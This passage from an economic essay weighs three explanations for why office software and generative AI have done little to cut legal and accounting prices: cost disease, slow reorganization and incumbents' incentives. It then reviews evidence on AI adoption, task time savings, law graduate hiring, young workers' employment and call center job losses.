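Shared files also require everyone to follow the same filing rules, because a searchable archive is of little use if some lawyers keep the latest version of a document in their own folders. The court clerk's office in Manatee County, Florida, comes close to a direct test of the reorganization explanation, because most of its possible savings from e-filing depended on giving up paper copies. Legal rules prevented this, so better management alone could not have achieved those savings.

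With AI, much depends on who reviews the work. In an invented example, a junior lawyer costs $100 an hour and a partner $300.

| | Junior hours | Partner hours | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior drafts, partner reviews | 6 | 2 | 8 | $1,200 |
| AI drafts, partner checks everything | 1 | 4 | 5 | $1,300 |
| AI drafts, junior checks first | 3 | 2 | 5 | $900 |

AI cuts the total from eight hours to five in both cases. But if the partner has to check every citation, the document costs more than before. The firm saves money only if it trains juniors to check the AI's work and the partner trusts them to do it.

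Training juniors is an unmeasured investment. If they learned to draft by writing the first versions that AI now produces, the firm needs another way to teach them, probably in hours it can't bill, which lowers measured productivity at first. A firm that skips the training would show the opposite of a J-curve, because its figures would look good for several years, until it ran short of experienced lawyers.

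### What would refute the explanation

The main objection is that anyone can blame a tool's disappointing results on unmeasured investment. In the law office example, year 1 would look the same if the templates turned out to be useless, so a dip in productivity is not evidence that a recovery will follow.

If productivity did not catch up after several decades, that would count heavily against the explanation. It did catch up in the American economy as a whole, where computers' contribution to output growth rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year to about 1 point in the late 1990s, though much of the measured gain came from making computers rather than using them. Law has had no comparable surge, some fifty years after Lexis opened. If law firms' productivity was actually flat from 1987 to 2006, and unmeasured investment alone made it appear to decline, that investment would have had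 to grow from nothing to about 39 percent of the firms' measured output (1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.39). It is hard to believe that firms invested that much in templates, training and new procedures.

The explanation would also fail if firms that reorganized did no better than firms that bought the same tool and changed nothing. The 5 percent advantage among large companies is evidence against that, but professional offices may differ. A fair test would be to record which firms changed their drafting, review and training, then count the contracts or audits of similar quality that each firm finished over the next five years.

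The researchers would have to set that deadline before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always ask for more time. Forty years would be too long for AI if it can do some of the reorganizing itself.

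## Incumbents' incentives, and a test of the three explanations

A law firm that has retrained its people and redesigned its work may still have little reason to charge clients less. This is the third explanation for why office tools did so little for productivity and prices, and Curl and colleagues argue that it will also apply to AI. AI makes outputs such as briefs and contracts cheaper to produce, but clients pay for outcomes such as a settled dispute, which may cost as much as before.

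The explanation combines four mechanisms. Lawyers who charge by the hour earn less on a job when they finish it faster. Clients struggle to judge legal work, so they may not switch to a cheaper provider. Licensing and ownership rules keep some cheaper providers out of the market. Opposing lawyers may spend the time they save on extra work against each other.

High prices alone don't protect jobs, because a firm that adopts a tool and keeps the whole saving needs fewer people for the same work. Jobs are safe only if firms avoid the tool or find more work to do, so a forecaster needs to know which mechanism is operating.

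### Hourly and fixed fees

Suppose a firm charges $400 an hour and pays the lawyer $150 an hour for a brief that takes 20 hours. Software that costs $300 per brief would cut the time to 12 hours.

| | Before | Software, hourly fee | Software, fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $8,000 | $4,800 | $8,000 |
| Lawyer's pay | $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Software | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Firm's profit | $5,000 | $2,700 | $5,900 |

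With an hourly fee, the client saves $3,200 and the firm's profit on the brief falls by 46 percent, so the firm has a good reason not to buy the software. With a fixed fee, the firm gains $900 and so has a reason to buy it, but the client gains nothing until a competitor offers a lower price.

Hourly billing weakens the reward for speed but does not remove it. A busy firm can sell the eight hours it saved to other clients, which recovers $2,000 of the lost profit. It could also raise its rate to about $592 an hour, which would restore the original profit and still cut the client's bill by 11 percent.

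Competition can also force a firm to adopt a tool that lowers its revenue. Most of the large law firms in the Cowen Group's 2013 survey had used predictive coding, and most gave cost as the reason, although such firms mainly billed by the hour. Clients were also getting larger discounts on standard rates, but weak demand after the financial crisis could have produced those discounts too, so they don't prove that savings from software reached clients.

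### Clients who can't judge the work

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't reliably judge its quality even after using it. Curl and colleagues, following the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, describe legal services this way. A client who wins a case may have had a skilled lawyer or a strong case, and even another lawyer may find it hard to tell which. Many clients rely instead on signs of prestige, such as where the lawyer went to law school. A new firm that uses software to do the same work at half the price may struggle to convince them that the work is as good.

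This problem also complicates the case for fixed fees. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns more by stopping early, and a client who can't judge the work may not notice.

Large companies have a partial solution because they employ their own lawyers, who can judge outside work and, being salaried, gain nothing from a longer bill. Corporate clients can also change how law firms work, as their refusal to pay for first-year associates shows. In a 2023 survey of nearly 300 chief legal officers, 87 percent said their role was shifting from limiting legal risk to advising on business strategy. That is their own account of their importance, and it doesn't show whether their companies pay less for legal work.

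The highest rates, over $2,300 an hour for some partners, are at large firms whose clients are best able to judge a lawyer's quality. If difficulty in judging quality were the main reason for high prices, lawyers for individuals should be able to charge the most. Competition to have a better lawyer than the other side more likely explains the large firms' rates.

### Who may give legal help

Unauthorized practice rules bar nonlawyers from applying legal knowledge to another person's situation, and breaking them is a felony in some states. LegalZoom, an online company that prepares legal documents from customers' answers to simple questions, has faced claims under these rules for years.

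| Year | State | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Missouri | Customers | LegalZoom paid compensation and changed its business model |
| 2015 | North Carolina | State bar | A consent judgment set conditions on its service |
| 2017 | California | Trademark lawyers | Lawsuit over its trademark service |
| 2024 | New Jersey | A customer | Class action |

The claims against LegalZoom raised its costs and changed its product, but the company is still in business. A bigger effect may be on companies that never started because they feared similar claims, though nobody can count those.

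A nonprofit called Upsolve had more trouble. Debt collectors' lawsuits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70 percent of the people sued lose because they never respond. New York lets defendants respond by checking boxes on a form, but one box is for "laches", a defense based on unreasonable delay. Upsolve began training volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. A judge agreed in 2022, but an appeals court threw out the order in September 2025 because the judge had applied the wrong First Amendment test.

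A case in Illinois may show whether the rules apply to the maker of a chatbot. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's allegations. A woman settled a disability claim, and her lawyer later told her she could not reopen it. She consulted ChatGPT, fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings, which contained an invented citation. The law lets people represent themselves, so Nippon sued OpenAI. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice.

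The case was still pending in October 2026, and a ruling may leave much unresolved. Nippon relies on a mid-1800s Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services seems to fit better. The rules have not kept people from using chatbots. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. So far, the rules seem to restrict specialized services like Upsolve's more than general chatbots.

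Regulators defend the rules as consumer protection. The Tennessee Supreme Court says its licensing requirements are meant to protect the public and ensure competent representation, and acknowledges that they limit the supply of legal services and raise their cost. If clients can't judge quality, a license assures them of a minimum standard. This is a good reason for some restriction, although the lawyers who give it also benefit from having fewer competitors. By early 2026, seven states had adopted an intermediate option, a license for people who aren't lawyers to provide limited legal services, and ten more were considering one.

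### Who may own a law firm

Most American states let only lawyers own law firms or share their fees. Hadfield argues that this keeps small firms inefficient. Lawyers in the 2017 Clio study charged an average of $260 an hour, but they were paid for so few of their hours that they received only $52 for each hour at work. Hadfield estimates that large businesses with central billing and marketing could sell legal services for $30 to $50 an hour. That would cut the $260 price by more than 80 percent, far more than any of the four tools did, but it is only a projection.

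In 2020, Arizona let nonlawyers own law firms, and Utah created a regulatory sandbox, a program that exempts approved providers from ownership rules, unauthorized practice rules or both. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), written by three researchers who favor such reforms, reports that the number of authorized providers in Arizona rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in April 2025, while Utah's fell from 39 to 11. Utah's number fell because regulators there narrowed the eligibility criteria.

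The contrast is good evidence that rules determine how many new providers enter the market, but it is not evidence about prices. Arizona's court hoped for cheaper help with problems such as divorces and evictions, but the new firms increasingly concentrate on personal injury cases and mass torts (lawsuits over harm to many people). Lawyers for the injured usually take a share of the award, so a firm that cuts its costs may increase its profit without lowering the client's fee.

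The evidence on harm is also disputed. The *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* comes from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver that developed the model Utah largely followed. In related figures, IAALS counts 14 consumer complaints in Utah by January 2024, or one for every 4,011 services. That rate is reassuring only if clients can recognize bad legal work, which they find difficult. In Arizona, the Arizona Republic found that clients or others had accused 10 percent of licensed firms of misconduct, according to The Washington Times (2026), while the Stanford researchers had found official disciplinary proceedings against only two firms. Accusations and official proceedings measure different things, and neither figure comes with a comparable rate for ordinary law firms.

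Arizona has since adjusted its program. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025) requires compliance audits twice a year. It also raised the ownership stake at which an investor without decision-making power must apply for approval, from 10 to 25 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) reports that the firms must now serve some people in Arizona and provide legal services themselves instead of only referring clients elsewhere. The state had approved more than 150 applications by April 2026.

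Most recent changes in other states have instead tightened restrictions on dealings with nonlawyer-owned firms. California has barred its lawyers from sharing fees with firms owned by nonlawyers since January 2026, and Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry* reports a similar law in Illinois. Washington's state bar, however, has approved a trial of nonlawyer ownership.

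Tennessee considered letting non-lawyer investors own law firms but decided on 2 October 2026 to keep its ban (O'Brien, 2026). The Beacon Center (2026), a free-market think tank, had told the court that outside investment would pay for technology that cuts costs. Business groups and defense lawyers replied in a letter published by ATRA (2026), a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, that outside investors would threaten lawyers' independence. The business groups also have an interest in the outcome, because investors could finance more lawsuits against the companies they represent.

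England and Wales opened their market earlier, through the Legal Services Act 2007. The Act reserves only six kinds of legal work for authorized people, including conducting lawsuits and speaking in court, so anyone may give most other legal advice. It also allows nonlawyers to own law firms, which can choose between two licensing bodies, the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board. In 2024 the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators, criticized the Solicitors Regulation Authority for failing to act effectively before the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed, and it later proposed sanctions. Curl and colleagues describe this system but do not compare prices, so their account doesn't show whether open competition makes legal work cheaper.

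### Opposing lawyers and the judge

A standard economic model of contests, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how opposing lawyers can use up a saving. Suppose two sides are fighting over an amount V. They do x and y units of legal work, and each unit costs c. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total work, the first side can expect to gain

V × x / (x + y) − c × x.

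A side benefits from adding work as long as V × y / (x + y)² is greater than c. When both sides do the same amount, they stop at x = V / (4c), and each has spent c × x = V / 4.

In a $1 million dispute, each side therefore spends $250,000 whatever a unit of legal work costs. If AI halves that cost, each side does twice as much work, pays the same total and has the same even chance of winning. The demand elasticity of legal work in this model is 1, so the number of lawyers doesn't change either if firms pass all the savings on to clients. Actual spending can be even higher than the model predicts. According to a 2017 survey, patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost each side $500,000.

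The result depends on both sides having the tool. If only one side's costs halve, its chance of winning rises from one-half to two-thirds. This is an important reply to Curl and colleagues, because many people in court have no lawyer. A person who uses AI to answer a debt collector's lawsuit, instead of losing by default, gets a better outcome even if the collector uses AI too. The escalation argument fits disputes between two well-funded companies much better than cases like this.

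Extra work can also be worthwhile. The American merger agreements that grew from 35 to 88 pages became harder to read, rising from "grade 20" to "grade 30" on a scale of linguistic complexity. John Coates defends the growth as a response to real risks. Other scholars argue that German contracts work about as well with fewer words, which suggests that some of the American length comes from the threat of lawsuits. Page counts alone can't show whether the added length is worthwhile, and a better test would be whether longer agreements lead to fewer or cheaper disputes.

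Contract negotiations are also less adversarial than lawsuits, because a good clause can benefit both parties. Other work, such as writing a will, has no opponent. Curl and colleagues accept that their argument about escalation doesn't apply there.

In court, judges have to handle the extra work. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Even a small increase causes delay. Suppose a judge receives 100 motions a month and can decide 100. If filings rise by 20 percent, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and after a year a new motion waits about 2.4 months, however quickly the lawyers wrote it.

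Judges can respond by making it harder to sue or by delegating decisions to assistants, as some state courts already do in debt cases. Hiring more judges would be expensive. Arbel calculated that moving all spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent, but they would probably need to double it. Judges might also use AI, and one early report suggests it is helping Brazilian courts close cases faster. Curl and colleagues want people to keep making the decisions, which they acknowledge is a value judgment.

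Judges' time belongs with cost disease, because judging stays slow while other tasks speed up. Curl and colleagues present it as part of one argument, but it has little to do with lawyers' incentives, so some of the remedies differ. A court can reduce escalation by appointing one neutral expert instead of two partisan ones, but only more judges or faster judging will shorten the wait for a decision.

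### What each explanation predicts

| | Cost disease | Reorganization | Incumbents' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rise with wages, though a useful tool slows the rise for a time | Show little benefit at first, then rise more slowly or fall | Stay high for clients even when tasks become cheaper |
| Timing | A limited gain that levels off | Years of little gain, then a catch-up | Little gain for clients until fees, rules or competition change |
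| Differences between firms | Small among firms with the same mix of tasks | Firms that redesign their work gain more | Fixed-fee, in-house and outsider-owned offices save more time |
| Differences between jurisdictions | Small where wages and tasks are similar | Small, unless rules block new procedures | Lower prices where outsiders may compete |

The three explanations can all be true at once, so the test is which one accounts for most of what happened with a particular tool. The opposing-lawyer mechanism can also be tested separately. If it holds, simple wills will become cheaper but lawsuits will not, even in the same state and at the same firm.

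### How the predictions compare with the record

| Tool | What happened | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Word processor | Secretarial jobs fell faster after almost every secretary had a computer | Reorganization |
| Spreadsheet | Accountants' output per hour rose until 2012, then stalled | Undecided |
| Legal databases | Prices kept rising, with no lasting surge in measured productivity | Cost disease for prices, undecided for productivity |
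| Document-review software | Large firms adopted it quickly, but review was a small share of billed hours | Cost disease |
| E-filing in courts | Savings were largest where paper disappeared | Reorganization |
| Electronic tax filing | Tax preparers' jobs grew at first, then fell | Incentives, weakly |

Reorganization explains the delay with word processors better than the alternatives do. No licensing rule protected typists, and employers, who paid their wages, gained directly from needing fewer of them. The savings still took decades, because managers first had to start doing their own typing.

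Hourly billing may explain why lawyers fared better than their secretaries. Law firms generally bill for lawyers' time and treat secretaries' pay as overhead, so cutting secretaries raises profit while cutting lawyers' hours reduces revenue. If this explanation is right, we would expect legal secretaries' jobs to have declined faster than secretarial jobs in general. They did, slightly, but the two rates come from different surveys and periods.

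The price record for legal databases favors cost disease. Legal prices were already rising quickly in the 1960s, before Lexis opened, and lawyers' pay has probably kept pace with pay elsewhere. But incumbents would also have had an incentive to keep prices high before Lexis. The productivity record can't distinguish between these two explanations, because official price indexes mostly track hourly rates and can miss time savings.

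The financial crisis provides some evidence that law firms had market power. Growth in legal prices slowed sharply within a year, although no new tool had appeared. The speed of the change suggests that firms had been able to charge more while demand was strong. But general inflation also fell in those years, so we can't tell from the slowdown how much more.

Document-review software needs no special explanation, because review took up so few of lawyers' billed hours. Opposing lawyers may also have asked for more documents as searching became cheaper, but the spending figures for large companies end too early to show whether they did.

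The courts that adopted e-filing had salaried staff and public budgets, so they could keep the benefit of any hours they saved. In Manatee County, a requirement to keep paper copies prevented most of the potential savings. That rule blocked reorganization without protecting any firm from competition, so a difference between jurisdictions doesn't always mean incumbents are protecting themselves.

Tax preparation is the best evidence for the licensing mechanism. Most American states let anyone prepare tax returns for a fee, and software companies can sell directly to taxpayers. The number of tax preparers fell between 2008 and 2018, while the number of lawyers grew. But most tax returns involve no opponent and follow a standard form. Lawyers who write simple wills would therefore be a fairer comparison, though the employment surveys don't count them separately.

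Comparing accounting with law supports the same conclusion. Both professions adopted the same general office software and have often charged by the hour. Yet accountants' output per hour rose far more than lawyers' between 1997 and 2012, and hourly billing alone can't explain that gap. Accountants rarely face an opponent doing the same work against them, and unlicensed firms can compete for bookkeeping and most tax work. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both data series have problems and growth in accountants' output per hour later stalled.

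### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most useful test would compare how the same tool changes working hours under hourly and fixed fees, a comparison missing from the records of the four earlier tools. A large law firm could run this test by recording how long similar contracts take before and after it buys drafting software. If cost disease is the main constraint, hours should fall by about the same amount under both kinds of fee. If incentives matter most, hours should fall further under fixed fees. If reorganization matters most, hours should fall furthest in the teams that changed their procedures, whichever fee they charge. The firm would have to assign contracts to each kind of fee at random, because clients who ask for fixed fees may bring simpler work.

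In personal injury lawsuits, the injured person's lawyer usually takes a share of the award, while the defendant's lawyer often bills by the hour. Both work on the same case under the same rules, so if hourly billing slows adoption, the injured person's lawyer should start using a new tool sooner. The defendant's side usually has more documents to search, though, so this test works better for drafting than for document review.

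To test the effect of licensing and ownership rules, researchers could compare the full price of an uncontested divorce in Arizona and in neighboring states since 2021. The requirement that Arizona's new firms serve at least some local clients should make the comparison more informative from 2026. Researchers could also test the effect of ending such a program in Utah, whose sandbox is due to expire in 2027. If the sandbox has lowered prices, they should rise relative to prices elsewhere once its providers have to leave the market.

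## What AI use has shown in the professions so far

Generative AI, which produces text and code on request, reached a mass audience when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its effects on professional work should appear in this order: people adopt the tool and save time on particular tasks, output or prices respond, firms change how many beginners they hire, and total employment changes. Forecasters can use the record of the earlier tools to judge what to expect at each stage.

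| Stage | If AI follows the earlier tools | A break from the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Quick for cheap software, slow where offices must buy equipment and reorganize | Nearly all professionals use AI for most of their work within a few years |
| Time per task | Large savings on a narrow set of tasks | Large savings across most of the job |
| Prices | Hourly rates keep rising | The price of finished work falls sharply |
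| Hiring | Fewer openings for beginners | Fewer openings for experienced professionals too |
| Total employment | Support jobs shrink over decades while professional jobs grow | Professional jobs shrink within a few years |

### Adoption

Chatbots have spread through offices much faster than word processors did. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants and legal professionals. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one on the job, compared with 93 percent where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained people. In 1983, nearly twenty years after IBM's first word processing typewriter, fewer than a quarter of the American secretaries in Honeywell's survey had a word processor at their own desks. Cost explains much of the difference,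 since a chatbot runs on a computer the office already owns.

Having tried a chatbot once is a weak measure of regular use, though. Only 7 percent of workers with no employer support used one daily, compared with 28 percent of those with all three kinds of support. Use has probably grown since 2024. American law firms' technology budgets rose 9.7 percent, according to LawNext (2026).

Some Danish offices had also begun to reorganize. In workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. About a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly, and some legal professionals were writing their employers' rules for it. The reorganization explanation predicts this kind of complementary investment. Supervising AI also uses up part of the time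 AI saves.

### Time saved on tasks

In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed in September 2025, AI raised productivity on individual tasks by 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and by 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Most of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT models or tools for a single field. Better models have since replaced them, so the same tasks would probably take less time now. But over 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so it would be a mistake to apply their results to a whole professional job. Some of the gains may also have come from people handing in AI's text unchanged.

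The most detailed evidence on accounting comes from Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025). They surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, working with a company that sells AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week and moved about 8.5 percent of their time away from routine data entry. They also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, according to CFO Dive.

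The time moved away from data entry can't explain most of the extra clients. An accountant who does the same work in 91.5 percent of the time can serve about 9 percent more clients (1 ÷ 0.915 = 1.09), not 55 percent more. AI may have sped up other tasks too, or accountants with many clients may have been more eager to adopt it. Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms in their data chose to use AI. To address this, they registered an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do the same kinds of tasks with or without AI, planned for November 2024 to June 2025. The AI they studied therefore dates from about mid-2025 or earlier.

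Senior accountants gained more from the software than juniors did, according to Stanford's business school. Seniors stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while juniors more often accepted answers it had flagged as uncertain. In experiments with simple tasks, by contrast, novices usually gain the most. If Choi and Xie's finding holds more widely, firms have a reason to prefer experienced staff even though beginners cost less.

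Saving time on a task doesn't necessarily reduce a worker's hours. In the Danish survey, 85 percent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Even in the workplaces with the most support, only 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. So far AI looks more like the earlier tools than like a machine that does most of a profession's work, but the survey covers only chatbots from 2024.

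### Output and prices

In accounting, there is some evidence that the savings reach the finished product. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study by John Gallemore and three co-authors, who used more than 76 million job advertisements from 2014 to 2023 to study about 6,800 public companies. Companies that used more AI in accounting filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical company's audit costs fell by roughly $425,000. These companies were no more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

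The study covers machine learning and language software from before generative AI, so it can't measure the effect of chatbots. Companies that invest in AI may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the savings. Still, the study found that a finished piece of professional work, the audit, became cheaper, and the figures for law firms don't measure savings of that kind.

Law firms' hourly rates are rising faster than before. Thomson Reuters reports that the rates American firms agreed with clients rose by 7.0 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026 (*Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026*, 2026), and by almost 10 percent at the 100 largest firms. Overall legal prices have risen by about 4 percent a year since 2009. With rates up 7 percent, a contract costs the client less only if lawyers cut the hours they spend on it by more than 6.5 percent (1 ÷ 1.07 = 0.935), and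 rates alone can't show whether they do.

Clients also bought more billable hours. Thomson Reuters reports that total hours rose by 2.7 percent over the same year while hours per lawyer fell by 0.4 percent, which implies that the firms had about 3 percent more lawyers (1.027 ÷ 0.996 = 1.031). If AI was removing billable hours, new work more than replaced them. Some of that work was related to AI, and LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in revenue at large firms to this demand and to higher rates.

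In January 2026, Thomson Reuters forecast steep declines in demand, with a possible contraction by midyear, LawNext reported. But by August, demand was on pace for its strongest year since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026).

Law firms can also save time with AI without charging clients any less. On average, they collect 85.6 percent of the value of their associates' work and write off or discount the rest. If an associate records 100 hours on a matter, for example, the client might pay for 86. If AI eliminates the 14 unpaid hours, the client's bill stays the same and the associate can bill those hours to someone else, so hourly billing does little to discourage this use of AI. The share of hours firms can save this way is smaller than 14 percent, because part of the shortfall comes from discounts rather than wasted hours.

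### Law graduates and accounting vacancies

The law school class of 2025 found 7.7 percent fewer jobs than the class before it, but it was also 7.0 percent smaller. Gray and Taylor (2026) report in *Employment for the Class of 2025* that 92.8 percent of graduates had jobs in March 2026, the second-highest rate on record. A record 84.6 percent had jobs for which they needed a law license or were expected to get one. Both rates cover only the 35,139 graduates whose employment status was known. About 29,700 of them had such jobs, down from about 31,900 a year earlier but well above the roughly 24,400 for 2017.

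Much of the fall had nothing to do with AI. The federal government froze hiring in January 2025, and the number of graduates it employed fell by 37 percent. Public interest jobs fell by 14 percent. Law firms accounted for only about a third of the lost jobs (941 of 2,716).

Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5 percent fewer graduates, their first reduction since the class of 2014. This cut is more worrying because the smaller graduating class probably doesn't explain it, since the largest firms pay the most and can usually fill their places. Gray, who heads the National Association for Law Placement, asks whether it is a correction after several years of extraordinary hiring or the start of a lasting change driven partly by generative AI.

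The next class will probably have a harder time getting hired at these firms, because the firms recruit heavily from their summer programs. The average office's summer 2025 group of second-year students was the smallest since 2020, according to The National Jurist's *NALP report*, although 97 percent of the students received job offers.

Law firms still want associates but prefer experienced ones. Associates' hours rose in the second quarter of 2026. A report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting found that most firms planned to prioritize hiring experienced associates from other firms through 2027, according to Above the Law. They can't all do this for long, since associates become experienced only if some firm hires them as beginners. Law firms also hired fewer beginners after the financial crisis, so the recent fall in hiring them fits the older pattern. One year of decline is too little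 to show how much AI contributed.

In the study of 76 million advertisements, each additional AI specialist that a company sought for its accounting work was associated with about five fewer advertisements asking for accounting skills, and about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist. Gallemore speculates that a company that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants might now need two to oversee the process. AI roles made up less than 3 percent of advertisements in each area of accounting, and fewer advertisements don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

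### Why two large studies of young workers disagree

The strongest sign of a wider change comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The cause was weaker hiring, because young people in exposed occupations were not leaving their jobs more often.

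By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study led with 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a different calculation, so comparing 13 with 19 makes the gap appear to be growing faster than it is. The 11 percent fall amounts to about 3 percent a year, or about 28 percent per decade, which is roughly the rate at which legal secretaries' jobs declined. For half of entry-level jobs to disappear in five years, as Amodei said could happen, they would have to decline by about 13 percent a year.

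Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own results suggest other causes. The difference in growth between the most and least exposed groups was 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points after further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Education might be the real cause, or it might be the route by which AI affects hiring, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed occupations were also on a somewhat different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data.

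Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do a task outright, with no similar decline in occupations where they mainly use it as an assistant. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They linked their survey to government records through December 2024, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates rule out average changes of more than 2 percent, and they found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce it more than others.

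| | American study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters in exposed occupations |
| Data through | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations | Yes | Yes |
| Larger fall where employers adopted AI | Not tested | No |

The studies can both be right. Suppose junior employment in accounting falls by 10 percent both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, while it holds steady in less exposed occupations. The American method, which compares occupations, would show a gap of 10 percent, while the Danish method, which compares firms, would show none. The cause of such a fall could be unrelated to AI, such as firms correcting for too much hiring after the pandemic. But AI could also cause it, if firms stop hiring in anticipation of tools they haven't bought yet, or if clients use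 chatbots for work they once sent out. The Danish evidence counts mainly against the simplest account, in which a firm adopts a chatbot and then needs fewer juniors.

Labor law probably doesn't explain the difference, because Danish firms can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones. Timing might explain part of it. The Danish records end 18 months before the American ones, and during those months the models kept improving and the American gap kept widening. The Danish result therefore reflects the use of chatbots that better models have since replaced. An update with data through 2026 would be the most useful new evidence on this question, particularly if it showed that adopters had started to cut junior hiring faster than other firms.

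According to a Brookings review, the evidence on AI's current effects is inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgment about what caused the weak hiring, but the weak hiring itself is harder to dispute because it appears in both countries' records.

### Total employment in law

The American legal services industry employed 1.245 million people in July 2026, 1.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to FindLaw. Midsize firms and those ranked 101st to 200th in size have increased headcount by an average of more than 8 percent since January 2023, LawNext reports. Occupations exposed to AI are in general growing slowly. In the ADP data, employment across all ages rose about 4 percent in the most exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent overall.

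The industry total combines lawyers with paralegals and secretaries, so it could hide a loss of support jobs, which the earlier tools reduced most. Legal secretaries held about 156,300 jobs in 2024, after a decline that began long before chatbots. The federal employer survey counts lawyers, paralegals, accountants and bookkeepers separately, but only once a year, and its May 2025 count preceded much of the recent weakness in hiring.

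Growth at this stage fits the record of the earlier tools, but a large decline could still follow, as it did for secretaries.

### Call centers, where no one needs a license

A company can replace a call center worker with a chatbot without asking a court or a professional body. If licensing protects lawyers and accountants, call centers should lose jobs sooner, and they have. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that global call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. After rising year over year in every quarter since 2009, employment has now fallen for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest one. Other office jobs in the same middle-income countries kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause.

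So far the decline is equivalent to about 20 percent per decade, slower than the decline in legal secretaries. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent, but employment has fallen by far less.

New demand may be offsetting part of the labor saving. In a 2025 study cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If every call center had made that gain and nothing else had changed, log productivity would have risen by 0.140 while log employment fell by 0.054. The demand elasticity times the pass-through would then be about 0.61 (1 − 0.054 ÷ 0.140), so new demand would have offset about 60 percent of the labor saving. This is only an illustration, because many centers have not adopted AI and some chatbots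 handle calls without any worker.

In the Philippines, one of the largest providers of such services, contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to the industry's trade association. Employment can grow in one country while it falls worldwide if companies move work from expensive countries to cheaper ones. AI may encourage this. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. But Revelio found that call center jobs had stalled or declined in middle-income countries too, so the Philippines may be an exception, or the trade association may count more kinds of work than Revelio does.

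The association has also lowered its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The Straits Times points out that the old target required growth of about 9.6 percent a year from the 2025 level, while the industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025. The new target requires about 4 percent a year, so the cut seems partly to correct an unrealistic plan. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centers could also slow hiring, and a forecaster would have to separate that effect from AI's.

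People who leave call centers often end up earning less. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who change jobs go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent move into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent.

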